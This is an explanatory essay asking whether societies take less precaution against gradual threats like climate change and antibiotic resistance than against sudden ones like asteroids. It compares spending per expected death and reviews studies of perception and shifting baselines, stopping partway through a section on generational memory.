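# Why gradually arriving threats receive less precaution than sudden external ones

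## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Since at least the late 1980s, psychologists, historians and policy analysts have argued that societies prepare for sudden external dangers but neglect gradual ones, especially those that people produce themselves. An asteroid on course for Earth, for example, would arrive on a day that astronomers can name years ahead, whereas the climate warms by fractions of a degree per decade, with no date of arrival. Explanations for the neglect range from the evolution of the brain to the length of a politician's term. Writers have applied the idea to antibiotic resistance (the evolved ability of bacteria to survive antibiotics), soil erosion and public debt. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence, comparing its arrival with that of an alien civilisation.

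Something close to the asteroid case happened recently. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile first recorded 2024 YR4, an asteroid about the size of a 15-storey building. By late January, the estimated probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notice (IAWN, *2024 YR4*, 2026). The network had never issued one before, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) ranks the object as the most dangerous asteroid discovery in twenty years. Observatories around the world then tracked it, and within about a month the probability fell well below 1%. NASA later lowered it to 0.004%. There was still an estimated chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon, until NASA ruled that out using James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026.

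Warming has no date comparable to 22 December 2032. In *Missing the Slow Train*, a report for the Wilson Center, Olson (2016) gives an average warming rate of 0.13 °C per decade over the previous fifty years. He also cites a warning from the UN's climate panel that warming could reach 4.8 °C by the end of the century if emissions stay on their course.

The claim is that societies take less precaution against gradual threats than against sudden external ones. *Precaution* means spending money, making rules or putting in effort to reduce a harm before it happens. *Concern* is only worry, and people can be concerned without taking precautions. Voters may tell pollsters that climate change frightens them, for example, and still reject a fuel tax. A *gradual threat* is a danger whose harm or probability grows in small steps over years, with no single moment of arrival. A *sudden external threat*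 arrives at a definite moment and is not caused by the people it endangers.

It also makes little sense to compare spending on a small danger with spending on a large one. The usual measure of a danger's size is its *expected loss*, which is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, or $\sum_i p_i L_i$. Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people and will otherwise miss. Its expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 deaths. Suppose too that a drug-resistant infection will kill either 500 or 1,500 people over the next thirty years, at even odds. Its expected loss is also 1,000 deaths. The strict form of the claim is that a government facing both would take more precautions against the asteroid. This assumes that a dollar prevents about as many deaths in either case; where it does not, unequal spending may be sensible. Much of the popular writing compares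 headlines or budgets without estimating the losses on each side.

### Five differences in one claim

An asteroid differs from a warming climate in more than speed. It comes from outside, whereas people cause the warming. Nobody alive has seen a catastrophic impact, while hot summers and car exhaust are familiar. Astronomers can predict the date of an impact. An asteroid also benefits nobody, whereas the fuels that warm the climate heat homes and provide jobs, so precaution against warming means giving something up.

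The scores in this table are rough judgements, and some are open to dispute.

| Threat | Gradual or sudden | Self-made or external | Familiar or exotic | Undated or dated | Tied to benefits or purely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Gradual | Self-made | Familiar | Undated | Tied to benefits (energy) |
| Antibiotic resistance | Gradual | Self-made | Familiar | Undated | Tied to benefits (cures) |
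| Asteroids | Sudden | External | Exotic | Dated, once astronomers know the orbit | Purely harmful |
| Terrorism | Sudden | Mostly external | Exotic | Undated | Purely harmful |
| Pandemics | Sudden, over weeks or months | Mixed | Mixed | Undated | Mixed |

Pandemics fit the contrast between gradual and sudden external threats least well. A new virus usually comes from animals, but farming and air travel, which people value, help it spread. Most people are familiar with influenza but not with Ebola. A sudden threat also need not have a publicly known date, since only the attackers know in advance when a terrorist attack will happen.

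Because climate change and asteroids differ in all five columns, comparing them cannot show which difference matters. If governments do more about asteroids per expected death, the reason could be any one of the five differences or any combination of them, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 explanations that fit the observation equally well. A pair of threats that differed in only one column would be more informative. In the table, asteroids and terrorism come close to being such a pair, since they differ in little except the date. But they also differ in whether anyone intends the harm, and the table has no column for intent. Climate change and antibiotic resistance match in every column, so if one of them draws more action than the other, the cause must be something the table leaves out. Experimenters can avoid this problem by describing one hazard to different groups of people and changing a single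 feature at a time.

### From the nervous system to the Wilson Center

The psychologist Ornstein and the biologist Ehrlich gave an early version of the idea in *New World New Mind* (1989), arguing that human mental functions evolved for life in small groups on the African savanna and serve people badly in the modern world. Ornstein applied this to the greenhouse effect in *Why We Don't Listen* (1990). He argued that the nervous system registers sharp change and tunes out whatever is constant, much as people stop hearing an air conditioner soon after it starts. Ehrlich's evolutionary explanation is that early hominids did not cause changes in the climate and could do nothing about them, so natural selection did not favor the ability to detect change over decades.

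One of Ornstein's main examples was tobacco, which he expected to kill about 4 million Americans in the 1990s and which drew far less alarm than crack cocaine. This is weak evidence about gradualness because smoking was an old habit while crack was new, and because tobacco supported a large legal industry. Either difference could explain the lower alarm about tobacco, even if the speed of the harm had no effect.

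The best-known statement of the claim is *If only gay sex caused global warming*, an opinion piece that the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert wrote for the Los Angeles Times in 2006. Gilbert thought rising seas were more likely to flood lower Manhattan within a few decades than a terrorist was to set off a shoe bomb on an airliner, and he asked why the US government was spending billions of dollars a year against terrorism and essentially nothing against warming. His answer was that the brain evolved to respond to threats that are intended by someone, morally offensive, close in time and quick to develop. Olson, drawing on a talk Gilbert gave in 2010, calls these four features intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous, and adds that Gilbert tends to stress the last two most.

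Gilbert supports this with everyday cases. Anthrax killed roughly no one each year but worried people more than influenza, which killed 250,000 to 500,000, and he attributed the difference to intention. To illustrate abruptness, he asked readers to imagine a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone noticing. He also thought Los Angeles residents would have revolted if traffic had increased in a single day as much as it had over decades. Gilbert cites no experiment in which people faced the same danger at two speeds, though each of the four features could be tested separately.

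Gilbert's account and the popular claim also differ on asteroids. Terrorism has all four of his features, but an asteroid has only abruptness. It has no intentions and doesn't offend anyone's morals, and in 2025 an impact in 2032 was hardly imminent. So if people do take an asteroid seriously when its predicted impact date is years away, Gilbert's theory explains little of why they do.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the same two threats but emphasized different factors. In *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007), he observed that the Iraq War had cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was likely to. He explained the different reactions as a kind of intuitive cost-benefit analysis. Americans expected aggressive action on terrorism to help them soon at an acceptable cost, and expected action on climate to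 bring them little in the near future. In his account, memories of 9/11, outrage, inattention to probabilities and short-sightedness all influenced this judgment. Both explanations fit the American record, as one would expect when the two threats differ in so many ways.

Jared Diamond, who came to the subject through the history of lost societies, asked in *Easter Island's End* (1995) what the islanders were thinking when they cut down their last palm tree. He guessed that they never faced such a moment, because the forest shrank over decades. Trees began to grow back on abandoned gardens, only older people could remember the taller woods, and by the end the islanders were clearing saplings of no economic importance. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?*, he later used the phrase "creeping normalcy", which he credited to politicians, though "creeping normality" is more common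 today.

The phrase covers two mechanisms. The first is noise. In many places one summer differs from the next by a degree or more, while a trend of 0.13 °C per decade adds only about half a degree in forty years, so the swings hide the trend for a long time. The second is a *shifting baseline*, a standard of what is normal that moves with recent experience. If each year is slightly worse than the last, and people compare it only with the past few, no comparison will look alarming, however large the total change becomes.

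Easter Island is weak evidence for either mechanism. Diamond's account of what the islanders noticed is a conjecture, which he introduced with "I suspect". UC San Diego's *Earth's Future and Easter Island* mentions that some scientists think rats did more than people to destroy the forest, by eating the palm's seeds. The magazine that published Diamond's article later ran a piece titled *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable*. Diamond also supposed that carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs, whose jobs depended on felling trees, would have overridden anyone who gave a warning, so his explanation did not depend only on islanders failing to notice the deforestation. In the later text, he suggests that the most common failure may be a society's failure to tackle a problem it has already perceived. He often traces this to a clash of interests in which a few people gain a great deal from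 the harmful practice, while the many who lose by it each have only a small and distant reason to fight it.

Olson's 2016 report groups these ideas under the name "Slow Problems", meaning deterioration over decades, generations or centuries in which small, hardly noticeable changes add up to large effects. His examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change, diabetes and decaying bridges. He adds certainty and simple causation to Gilbert's four features, as two more that slow problems tend to lack. He also looks beyond the brain to the criteria editors use to choose news and to the timescales of government, where US political appointees stay in post for two years on average.

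The report also cites a rare numerical estimate, by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center, that changes slower than roughly 2–3% a year can escape public and political notice. Global deforestation and US population growth, at about 1% a year, were below that threshold, while college tuition and health-care costs, which were growing by more than 6%, made headlines. The estimate is somewhat plausible, since a quantity takes about 70 years to double at 1% a year and about 12 at 6%. But Olson gives no data to support the threshold, and some of his own examples fit it poorly. He cites a forecast that the number of people with diabetes would grow from 285 million in 2010 to 592 million in 2035, or about 3% a year, which is at the top of Rejeski's range. A rise in temperature also has no meaningful annual percentage, because the percentage depends on whether one measures from zero Celsius, zero Fahrenheit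 or absolute zero.

A year later, Olson and Rejeski (2017) narrowed the category in *Blindsided by Change*. They separated slow threats from abrupt ones such as oil spills, and also from acid rain and ozone thinning, which they describe as having emerged fairly rapidly. Excluding ozone thinning is awkward because governments acted on it. Sunstein, in *Why the apathy on climate change?*, calls it probably the closest environmental analogue to climate change, and says that public attention was easier to mobilise because people feared a huge rise in skin cancer. Analysts need to rate a threat's speed before they look at the response, because if they can reclassify a threat as fast once governments have dealt with it, no case can count against the claim.

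### The boiling frog

Writers who make the claim often illustrate it with a story about frogs. In the story, a frog that lands in boiling water jumps out at once, but a frog in cool water that is slowly heated stays until it cooks.

German physiologists tested whether frogs would stay in gradually heated water. In 1869 Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes. An intact frog tried to escape at 25 °C, but a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in the water. In 1872 Heinzmann heated the water far more slowly, from about 21 to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, and reported that a normal frog did not try to leave. In 1875 Carl Fratscher heated water over a similar range for more than two hours, at roughly 0.13 °C a minute, and two intact frogs stayed in it until they stopped breathing. William Sedgwick reviewed the conflicting results in 1888 and attributed them to the different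 rates of heating.

Modern biologists reject the story. A frog in boiling water would die there, as Douglas Melton of Harvard pointed out in 1995, and a frog in slowly warming water moves, because frogs regulate their temperature by changing place. *Does behavioral thermal tolerance predict distribution pattern and habitat use* describes how researchers now measure when frogs leave. They put a frog in a heated metal box with a lid it can easily push aside, and a sensor records its body temperature when it gets out. Animals usually leave before the heat disables them, according to *Heat-Induced Hatching*, a study of treefrog embryos. Estefany Guevara-Molina and two colleagues in São Paulo reported in 2020 that all 15 of their well-hydrated bullfrogs got out, at 35.9 °C on average, and that the rate of warming, from 0.17 to 0.87 °C a minute, made no difference. But of 15 severely dehydrated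 bullfrogs, 8 stayed and died.

The slowest of those rates roughly matches Heinzmann's and is still slightly faster than Fratscher's, and the bullfrogs were in a dry container, so this evidence does not completely refute the nineteenth-century results. That hardly matters for the claim about societies. A frog has only its own body to go by, while people learn of a warming climate from thermometers and long records, which register slow trends well, and can argue about it for decades before it hurts them. The journalist James Fallows, who had campaigned against the frog story since 2006, agreed in 2009 to accept its use by anyone who admits when telling it that real frogs behave otherwise.

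## Do gradual threats in fact receive less precaution?

One rough test is to divide yearly spending on a threat by the deaths it is expected to cause in an average year. If societies take less precaution against gradual threats, climate change and antibiotic resistance should each receive fewer dollars per expected death than asteroids. Antibiotic resistance receives far fewer, but climate change probably does not, at least if we use the usual totals for climate spending.

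### Asteroids

The largest item in NASA's spending on asteroids is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope the agency is building to find near-Earth objects (NEOs), which are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. Congress gave it $300 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). That is the most recent figure in law, because Congress had not passed a 2027 budget by mid-November 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

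The usual figure for expected deaths is 91 a year worldwide, from the National Research Council's *Risk Analysis* (2010), a chapter in a report on defending Earth against asteroids. Asteroids have killed hardly anyone in recorded history, so this number comes from a model, which the planetary scientist Alan Harris built. In simplified form it is

$$\text{expected deaths per year} = \sum_i f_i\,(1-c_i)\,D_i$$

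where $f_i$ is how often asteroids of size $i$ hit Earth, $c_i$ is the share of them that astronomers have already found and ruled out as threats, and $D_i$ is the average number of people one would kill. To estimate deaths from the smaller asteroids, researchers simulated impacts at random places on a population map. About three-quarters of the impacts killed nobody, because they hit oceans or empty land. For asteroids wider than 1.5 km, Harris assumed a global catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, rising to everyone for those above 10 km.

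Rare events therefore contribute a lot to the total. An impact that killed 700 million people once every 15 million years would add about 47 deaths a year to the average, even though nobody would die in almost every year. About half of the 91 deaths come from the large asteroids that astronomers had not yet found.

Dividing $300 million by 91 gives about $3.3 million per expected death. The result depends heavily on the estimate of deaths. A review by Open Philanthropy (2013), a grant-making organisation, lists several. NASA's 2003 study implied about 150 deaths a year once the search for the largest asteroids was mostly complete, with a range from 36 to 813. The council later estimated 91. In a 2012 talk, which Lakdawalla (2012) wrote up in *DPS 2012*, Harris gave a figure of 64 and said he expected it to fall to 33 after another 16 years of searching.

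| Estimate | Expected deaths per year | $300 million divided by deaths |
|---|---|---|
| NASA study, high end | 813 | $0.4 million |
| NASA study, central | about 150 | $2.0 million |
| National Research Council | 91 | $3.3 million |
| Harris in 2012 | 64 | $4.7 million |
| NASA study, low end | 36 | $8.3 million |
| Harris's forecast after more searching | 33 | $9.1 million |

The central estimates fall partly because astronomers keep finding asteroids and working out that they will miss. The search lowers the estimates without changing any asteroid's path, because the figure of 91 deaths reflects what people did not know in 2010. Not every later estimate is lower. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, a working draft from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, puts the remaining risk from asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide at about 16,000 deaths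 over the next century, or 160 a year.

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* that an object at least 140 m wide is more likely to hit Earth than an individual is to be struck by lightning. Over a 71-year life, their figures give chances of about 1 in 155 for the impact and 1 in 16,000 for lightning. They simulated the orbits of 5 million near-Earth objects over 150 years, and three hit Earth. From this they estimated that an object that size hits about once every 11,000 years. One hit more or fewer would have changed the rate by a third, but the result is in line with earlier studies.

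But the first probability is for an impact anywhere on Earth, and the second is for one person. Lightning strikes about 277 people a year in the United States alone. Nugent and colleagues acknowledge this difference and give no average number of deaths, because they think an average would hide the small chance of an enormous catastrophe. Their paper therefore helps us judge how often impacts happen, but it has no figure that could replace the 91 in the calculation.

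### Antibiotic resistance

Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project attributed 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to antibiotic resistance, meaning they think these deaths would not have happened if the drugs had worked. Spending at the asteroid rate of $3.3 million per death would require about $3.8 trillion a year, nearly 4% of world economic output.

The world spends far less than that on resistance. The total is hard to pin down because vaccines, clean water and hospital hygiene all prevent resistant infections, but budgets rarely list them as spending on resistance. The comparison doesn't need an exact total, though. Spending $10 billion a year would come to about $8,800 per death, and spending $100 billion would come to about $88,000, still less than a thirtieth of the asteroid rate.

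Spending per death can also be compared within the United States. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) received $197 million for its main programme on resistance in 2024. It estimates that resistant infections kill more than 35,000 Americans a year, so the programme spends about $5,600 per death. The 91 asteroid deaths a year are a worldwide figure. Americans are about 5% of the world's population, so their share is between four and five deaths a year, and $300 million comes to about $66 million per American death. Other agencies and hospitals also spend money on resistance, but even if the total were ten times the CDC's amount, spending per death would still be over a thousand times higher for asteroids.

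Resistance may receive less precaution for reasons other than being gradual. In *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (2019), the physicist Mark Boslough points out that governments rarely pay millions of dollars to save a life. They do so mainly in rich countries, in areas such as transport safety and nuclear power, where people face a risk they did not choose and somebody is legally liable. Elsewhere, saving a life can cost very little. He cites a chapter from the early 1990s on pneumonia, which was then killing 3.6 million people a year. Antibiotics costing 25 cents could have saved most of them. In 2014 a rescue operation in the Mediterranean saved 100,000 migrants for about $120 million, or $1,200 each, and the European Union then cut the funding.

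Pneumonia and drowning kill quickly, so a slow onset cannot explain why so little money went to saving those lives. The victims' poverty is a more likely reason, and it may also explain some of the neglect of resistance, which has its highest death rate in poor regions. Most victims of a random asteroid strike would also be poor, as Boslough notes. But nobody knows where an undiscovered asteroid will land, so Americans who pay for the telescope are protecting themselves too.

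### Climate change

Climate change gives the opposite result. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted about $1.9 trillion in public and private climate finance worldwide for 2023, more than 6,000 times the budget of the asteroid telescope. Nearly all of the climate money went to cutting emissions, for example through solar farms and electric cars.

Estimates of deaths are less certain. In a 2004 study, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that climate change caused 150,000 deaths a year. It has since projected about 250,000 a year between 2030 and 2050, from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat. Dividing $1.9 trillion by these figures gives $12.7 million and $7.6 million per death, both well above the $3.3 million for asteroids.

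Climate change would have to kill about 580,000 people a year for the two rates to be equal. The *Lancet Countdown*, an annual review of climate and health, reported in 2025 that heat killed about 546,000 people a year from 2012 to 2021. That count includes all heat deaths, many of which would have happened without any warming, but it leaves out deaths from floods, hunger and disease. The true number of deaths from climate change could be above or below 580,000, although it appears lower based on the WHO's figures.

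On this measure, the best-known gradual threat does not receive less precaution than the best-known sudden one. Gilbert complained in 2006 that the US government was spending essentially nothing against warming. Whether or not that was fair then, it was not true in 2023.

### The row that the committee removed

A 2010 National Research Council chapter has a table of expected deaths per year from various causes. It lists 3 to 7 for shark attacks, 91 for asteroids, 36,000 for earthquakes, 1 million for malaria and 5 million for tobacco. An early draft also had a row for climate change, with the WHO's figure of 150,000 deaths, but the steering committee removed it.

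Boslough, who sat on one of the report's panels, objected, and the council printed his dissent as an appendix. In *Minority Opinion*, Boslough (2010) writes that the committee gave two reasons. It worried that an argument about climate change would distract readers from asteroids, and it considered the climate figure irrelevant to the asteroid threat. In its own note under the table, the committee instead explained that its members did not think a reliable estimate was available, "among other reasons".

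He responded to the worry about distraction by saying that nobody should remove data from a report to avoid a political controversy. He rejected the charge of irrelevance because he considered climate change the most relevant comparison in the table. A large asteroid would kill most of its victims by changing the climate, so about half of the 91 deaths already depended on a judgement of how badly people would cope with a changed climate. Asteroids and climate change were also the only two entries that could cause a sudden global catastrophe, and preventing either requires international cooperation.

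His reply on relevance is convincing. The committee's point about reliability is better than its other two, since attributing deaths to climate change is difficult. But that point applies at least as much to asteroids. The same note describes the 91 asteroid deaths as a statistical calculation that assumes an ecological collapse, and the malaria and tobacco figures as inferences. The committee printed those figures with a warning, and it could have done the same for climate.

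Boslough also thought the 150,000 was a lower bound and the 91 an upper bound. The 150,000 left out the warming since 2000 and any chance of an abrupt change. The 91 was based on the assumption that a 1.5 km asteroid could cause a global catastrophe, when the best estimate was 3 km and astronomers had already found every asteroid of that size. Without the catastrophes, only about half of the 91 deaths would remain, and the telescope would cost about $6.6 million per expected death. But "upper bound" is too strong, because NASA's range went up to 813 and Newberry later estimated 160.

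He then compared the chances of a global catastrophe this century. For asteroids he gave 0.0005%, and for climate change more than 20% if a rise of 4 °C would be enough, or 2% if it would take 8 °C. With the 4 °C threshold, a climate catastrophe is more than 40,000 times more likely than an asteroid catastrophe. That ratio deserves little weight, because the climate probabilities came from presentations at a single conference in 2009 and depend on the emissions people expected then and on how much warming counts as a catastrophe. On what he considered the best assumptions, the asteroid probability was zero and a climate catastrophe was "infinitely more probable". His later work gives a reason to distrust that zero. In 2019 he asked readers to imagine a revolver pointed at their head after somebody has removed the only bullet. The calculated risk is zero, but few people would pull the trigger,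 because they might be wrong that the gun is empty.

### What the ratio leaves out

Dollars per expected death is a crude measure. Correcting its faults can change the result for climate change, but the result for antibiotic resistance is much harder to change.

The ratio's most serious fault is that it does not show how many deaths additional spending would prevent. In his 2012 talk, Harris estimated that spending about $1 billion over 16 years would lower the asteroid risk from 64 deaths a year to 33. Lakdawalla reports this as about $2 million per death avoided, which matches counting the full reduction of 31 deaths a year for 16 years. Astronomers can predict most orbits much further ahead, and if the benefit lasted a century, the cost would fall to about $320,000 per death avoided. Harris himself considered the surveys expensive as insurance and thought their real value was scientific.

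Finding an asteroid also doesn't stop it, so Newberry assumes that early detection gives only a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the deaths. He estimates that past searches cost $600 million and that, before anyone had searched, there was a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact that would kill 1.9 billion people. On these figures, the searches saved 1.9 billion × 1/5,000 × 1/20 = 19,000 lives in expectation, at about $31,600 each. His estimate for future searches is $75,000 per life, but it leaves out the 1 in 20 chance. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million. Future searches cost more per life because the early ones removed most of the risk.

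Successful precaution also makes spending per death look more generous than it is, because it reduces the number of deaths. According to the National Research Council, the expected number of deaths was over 1,000 a year before the searches. The 91 are those that remained in 2010. Dividing the telescope's budget by 1,000 instead gives $300,000 per death. Death counts for resistance and climate change likewise leave out the people whom hospital hygiene or flood defences have already saved.

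A single year's budget can also mislead, because a telescope is mostly a one-off cost. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows the White House planning to spend $304.2 million on all of NASA's planetary defence in 2026 and $346.3 million in 2027, but $81.0 million in 2028 and $74.0 million in 2030. These are requests, not what Congress approved. Taken at face value, they average about $178 million a year over the five years, or $2.0 million per expected death, and the rate falls to only $0.8 million by 2030. The 2026 figure can also understate spending, because it excludes the $324.5 million DART mission, which hit a small asteroid moon in 2022 to show that a spacecraft could shift the moon's orbit.

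The date of the figures matters even more. In 2013 Open Philanthropy put spending on the search at about $20 million a year, or $220,000 per expected death on the council's estimate. Spending per expected death is 15 times higher today, and the suddenness and external origin of asteroids cannot explain the increase because both are about the same now as in 2013.

Spending per death is lower for antibiotic resistance than for asteroids, even under the assumptions that narrow the gap most. With the $74 million planned for asteroids in 2030 and the highest estimate of asteroid deaths, 813 a year, asteroid spending comes to about $91,000 per death. Matching that rate for antibiotic resistance would take over $100 billion a year.

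For climate change, the doubts are mostly about what counts as precaution. The $1.9 trillion includes the whole cost of a solar farm, even the part a company would otherwise have spent on another power station. If a solar farm costs $100 million and a gas plant with the same output would have cost $80 million, precaution accounts for $20 million at most. If solar was the cheaper option, precaution may account for none of the cost. More than half of the $1.9 trillion was private money, and much of it went to projects that investors expected to make a profit. Nobody knows how much of the total people would have spent without concern about the climate.

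The table shows what happens if only a quarter of the money was really extra. The quarter is an assumption for illustration.

| Deaths per year | All $1.9 trillion counts | Only a quarter counts |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 (WHO's 2004 study) | $12.7 million | $3.2 million |
| 250,000 (WHO's projection) | $7.6 million | $1.9 million |
| 546,000 (all deaths from heat) | $3.5 million | $0.9 million |

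Every figure in the last column is below the $3.3 million for asteroids, though the first is only slightly below. With 250,000 deaths, climate change stays ahead of asteroids if at least 43% of the money was extra. So the simple claim may still be right about climate change, but defending it requires showing that most climate finance isn't precaution.

Counting future deaths also lowers the spending per death for gradual threats. Carbon dioxide from a coal plant will keep warming the planet for centuries, so most of the people who benefit from closing the plant this year have not yet been in danger. Dividing this year's spending by this year's deaths leaves them out. If climate change killed an average of 1 million people a year over the period that today's spending affects, the rate would be $1.9 million per death, even with all the money included. Similarly, each use of an antibiotic helps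 resistant bacteria spread, but the 2021 count of deaths from resistance does not include the harm to later patients. The risk from undiscovered asteroids, by contrast, is about the same each year.

The method does not work for threats that could cause human extinction. An asteroid that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from being born, and how much that matters is an ethical question. Newberry shows how much the result depends on the answer. He assumes that an asteroid at least 10 km wide has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that $10^{14}$ people will live in the future if humanity stays on Earth. Past searches then cost about $18,000 per life saved. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, one dollar would save around 500 million lives. He also estimates that future searches would cost under $1,800 per life saved, but this figure appears to leave out the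 1% chance of extinction, and including it would give about $180,000.

Boslough calls deaths per year a "flawed and confusing" proxy for harm even below that level. The measure leaves out famines, wars and migration after a disaster, and it becomes meaningless if one gives human survival infinite value, because any small probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite. No budget would then be large enough for either asteroids or climate change, so the two could not be compared. The astronomer Martin Rees used finite values when he once suggested that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. He assumed that an impact every few million years would kill a billion people, valued each life at several million dollars, and added a decade of the world's economic output for the recovery. His assumptions imply a few hundred deaths a year, well above the council's 91.

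### The version that survives

The strict claim that governments spend less per expected death on gradual threats than on sudden external ones is not true in general. It is true for antibiotic resistance, where the gap is too large for any plausible correction to close. It is probably false for climate change, judging by the published totals, but it could be true if people would have spent enough of the $1.9 trillion anyway.

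Asteroids may also be a poor stand-in for sudden threats. Earthquakes are sudden and mostly natural too, but to match the asteroid rate of $3.3 million per expected death, the world would have to spend about $119 billion a year on its 36,000 annual earthquake deaths. Asteroids cause very few expected deaths, and a telescope costs the same however few people it saves, so spending per expected death would look high even if nobody especially feared asteroids.

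Some gradual threats, though not all, receive far less precaution than their death tolls would suggest. The world spends vastly more per death on climate change than on antibiotic resistance, which is just as gradual. Slowness cannot explain that difference, though it may still make people less careful.

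## Do people notice slow change?

People who fail to notice a danger growing are unlikely to take precautions against it. This is the simplest psychological explanation for why people neglect gradual threats, and both Ornstein and Gilbert relied on it. Researchers have since tested it with weather posts, charts, altered photographs and jars of pennies. In most of these tests, people missed gradual changes or gave them less weight than sudden ones. But few of the researchers measured anything close to precaution, and a team that repeated one widely cited experiment did not get the same result.

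### Two billion posts

The best evidence on how quickly people get used to unusual weather comes from Twitter. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues studied what Americans compare current weather with. Someone could judge a warm March against the preindustrial climate, the Marches of their childhood, or the last few years. Few people could say which standard they use, so the researchers counted posts about the weather, assuming that people comment on what strikes them as unusual.

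The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts that 12.8 million users had sent from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those containing weather words. For each county and each week of the year, they used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference. Since then, some counties had warmed and others had cooled, and the change varied with the time of year. So a given temperature was new to people in one place, while people in another had experienced it for several years. This let the researchers compare how much the two groups posted about it, after adjusting for rain, humidity, cloud, the number of Twitter users and lasting differences between counties.

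In the coldest quarter of the data, people posted more during a week 3 °C colder than the reference when such cold was new, but not when they had experienced it for more than five years in a row. Cold from two to eight years earlier reduced comment on present cold, with the strongest effect from two to four years back, as one would expect if people treat those years as normal. In hot, humid weeks the extra comment faded even faster, although those estimates are less precise.

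People stopped remarking on extreme temperatures, but the temperatures still affected them. The researchers tested whether people had gone quiet because the temperature no longer bothered them, perhaps because they had bought better coats or air conditioners. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, using two programs that score how positive or negative the words are. Posts were more negative in extreme weeks, and this was still true after five to ten years of the same extremes. *The linguistic and emotional effects of weather on UK social media users* reports that suicide rates and visits to emergency departments also show no adaptation to rising temperatures.

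The result is weaker for heat than for cold, although heat is more relevant to global warming. The precise estimates come from cold weeks. For hot weeks, Moore and colleagues looked only at places with humidity above 80%, and without that restriction the effect was smaller and much less certain. They also studied only average temperatures, and they suspect that people get used to storms, floods and wildfires less easily.

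A larger problem is that posts may not measure noticing at all. People usually post for others who have lived through the same weather, and someone may know that winters have changed but see no point in posting about it every January. Moore and colleagues did check whether their measure was related to opinion. Counties where recent temperatures were high relative to the moving baseline had more people who believed in climate change, even after accounting for how much the county had warmed since the 1980s. The researchers describe this as an initial result, and it doesn't show whether those people supported any particular policy.

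### What a moving baseline does to a trend

The effect of such a baseline on steady warming is easy to calculate. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05 °C a year and people compare each year with the one five years before. The warming they perceive in year $t$ is

$$0.05\,t - 0.05\,(t-5) = 0.25$$

degrees. The year drops out of the formula, so the perceived change is 0.25 °C after ten years, after forty years and after a century. Measured from a fixed baseline, the change reaches 2 °C after forty years. What people perceive depends only on the speed of the warming and the age of the baseline. At Olson's rate of 0.13 °C per decade, it would be only 0.065 °C, far too little to stand out from the usual swings between summers.

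A sudden change differs from a gradual one, but only for a while. The table compares steady warming of 0.05 °C a year with a sudden, lasting jump of 2 °C. The baseline is the unweighted average of the temperatures from two to eight years earlier. This is a simplification, because Moore and colleagues found that the more recent of those years count for more.

| Years since the change began | Steady warming: actual | Steady warming: perceived | Sudden jump: actual | Sudden jump: perceived |
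|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 °C | 0 °C | 2 °C | 2 °C |
| 5 | 0.25 °C | 0.21 °C | 2 °C | 0.86 °C |
| 8 | 0.40 °C | 0.25 °C | 2 °C | 0 °C |
| 40 | 2 °C | 0.25 °C | 2 °C | 0 °C |

The sudden jump in temperature is far more noticeable than the steady warming in the first few years. By the eighth year, people consider the new temperature normal, and the steady warming is more noticeable. So a moving baseline makes sudden changes more noticeable for only a few years, and it would lead to more precaution against them only if somebody acted in that time.

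Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations of the 21st century with very high emissions. The United States became much hotter than its 1981–2010 average, but the average year was only slightly warmer than the moving baseline, and 26% of years seemed colder than normal. With lower emissions, the perceived warming would be even smaller. The projection depends on people continuing to judge the weather as they did in 2014–2016, even at temperatures well outside the range of the data. This is a strong assumption, especially if extreme heat starts to kill crops or shut down cities.

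### What older people remember

Baselines can also shift between generations. In 1995, Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his fellow fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so nobody measured the full decline, which had lasted a century.

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies that compared older people with younger ones, or experienced people with less experienced ones. The studies contained 77 measures of what people considered normal or how much change they had seen, and 64 of these showed a clear difference between the groups. In 55 of the 64 (86%), the older or more experienced group described a healthier past environment or reported more decline. The share was 22 of 23 for natural resources, mostly fish, and 24 of 31 for climate change.

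These percentages leave out 13 measures with unclear results. With them included, older people had the higher baseline in 71% of all measures and in 57% of those on climate change. Soga and Gaston counted only the direction of each result, not its size or statistical significance, because the studies differed too much to combine properly. They suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no difference between age groups never published. About four-fifths of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others who depend on nature for a living, so the results may not apply to people who work in offices.

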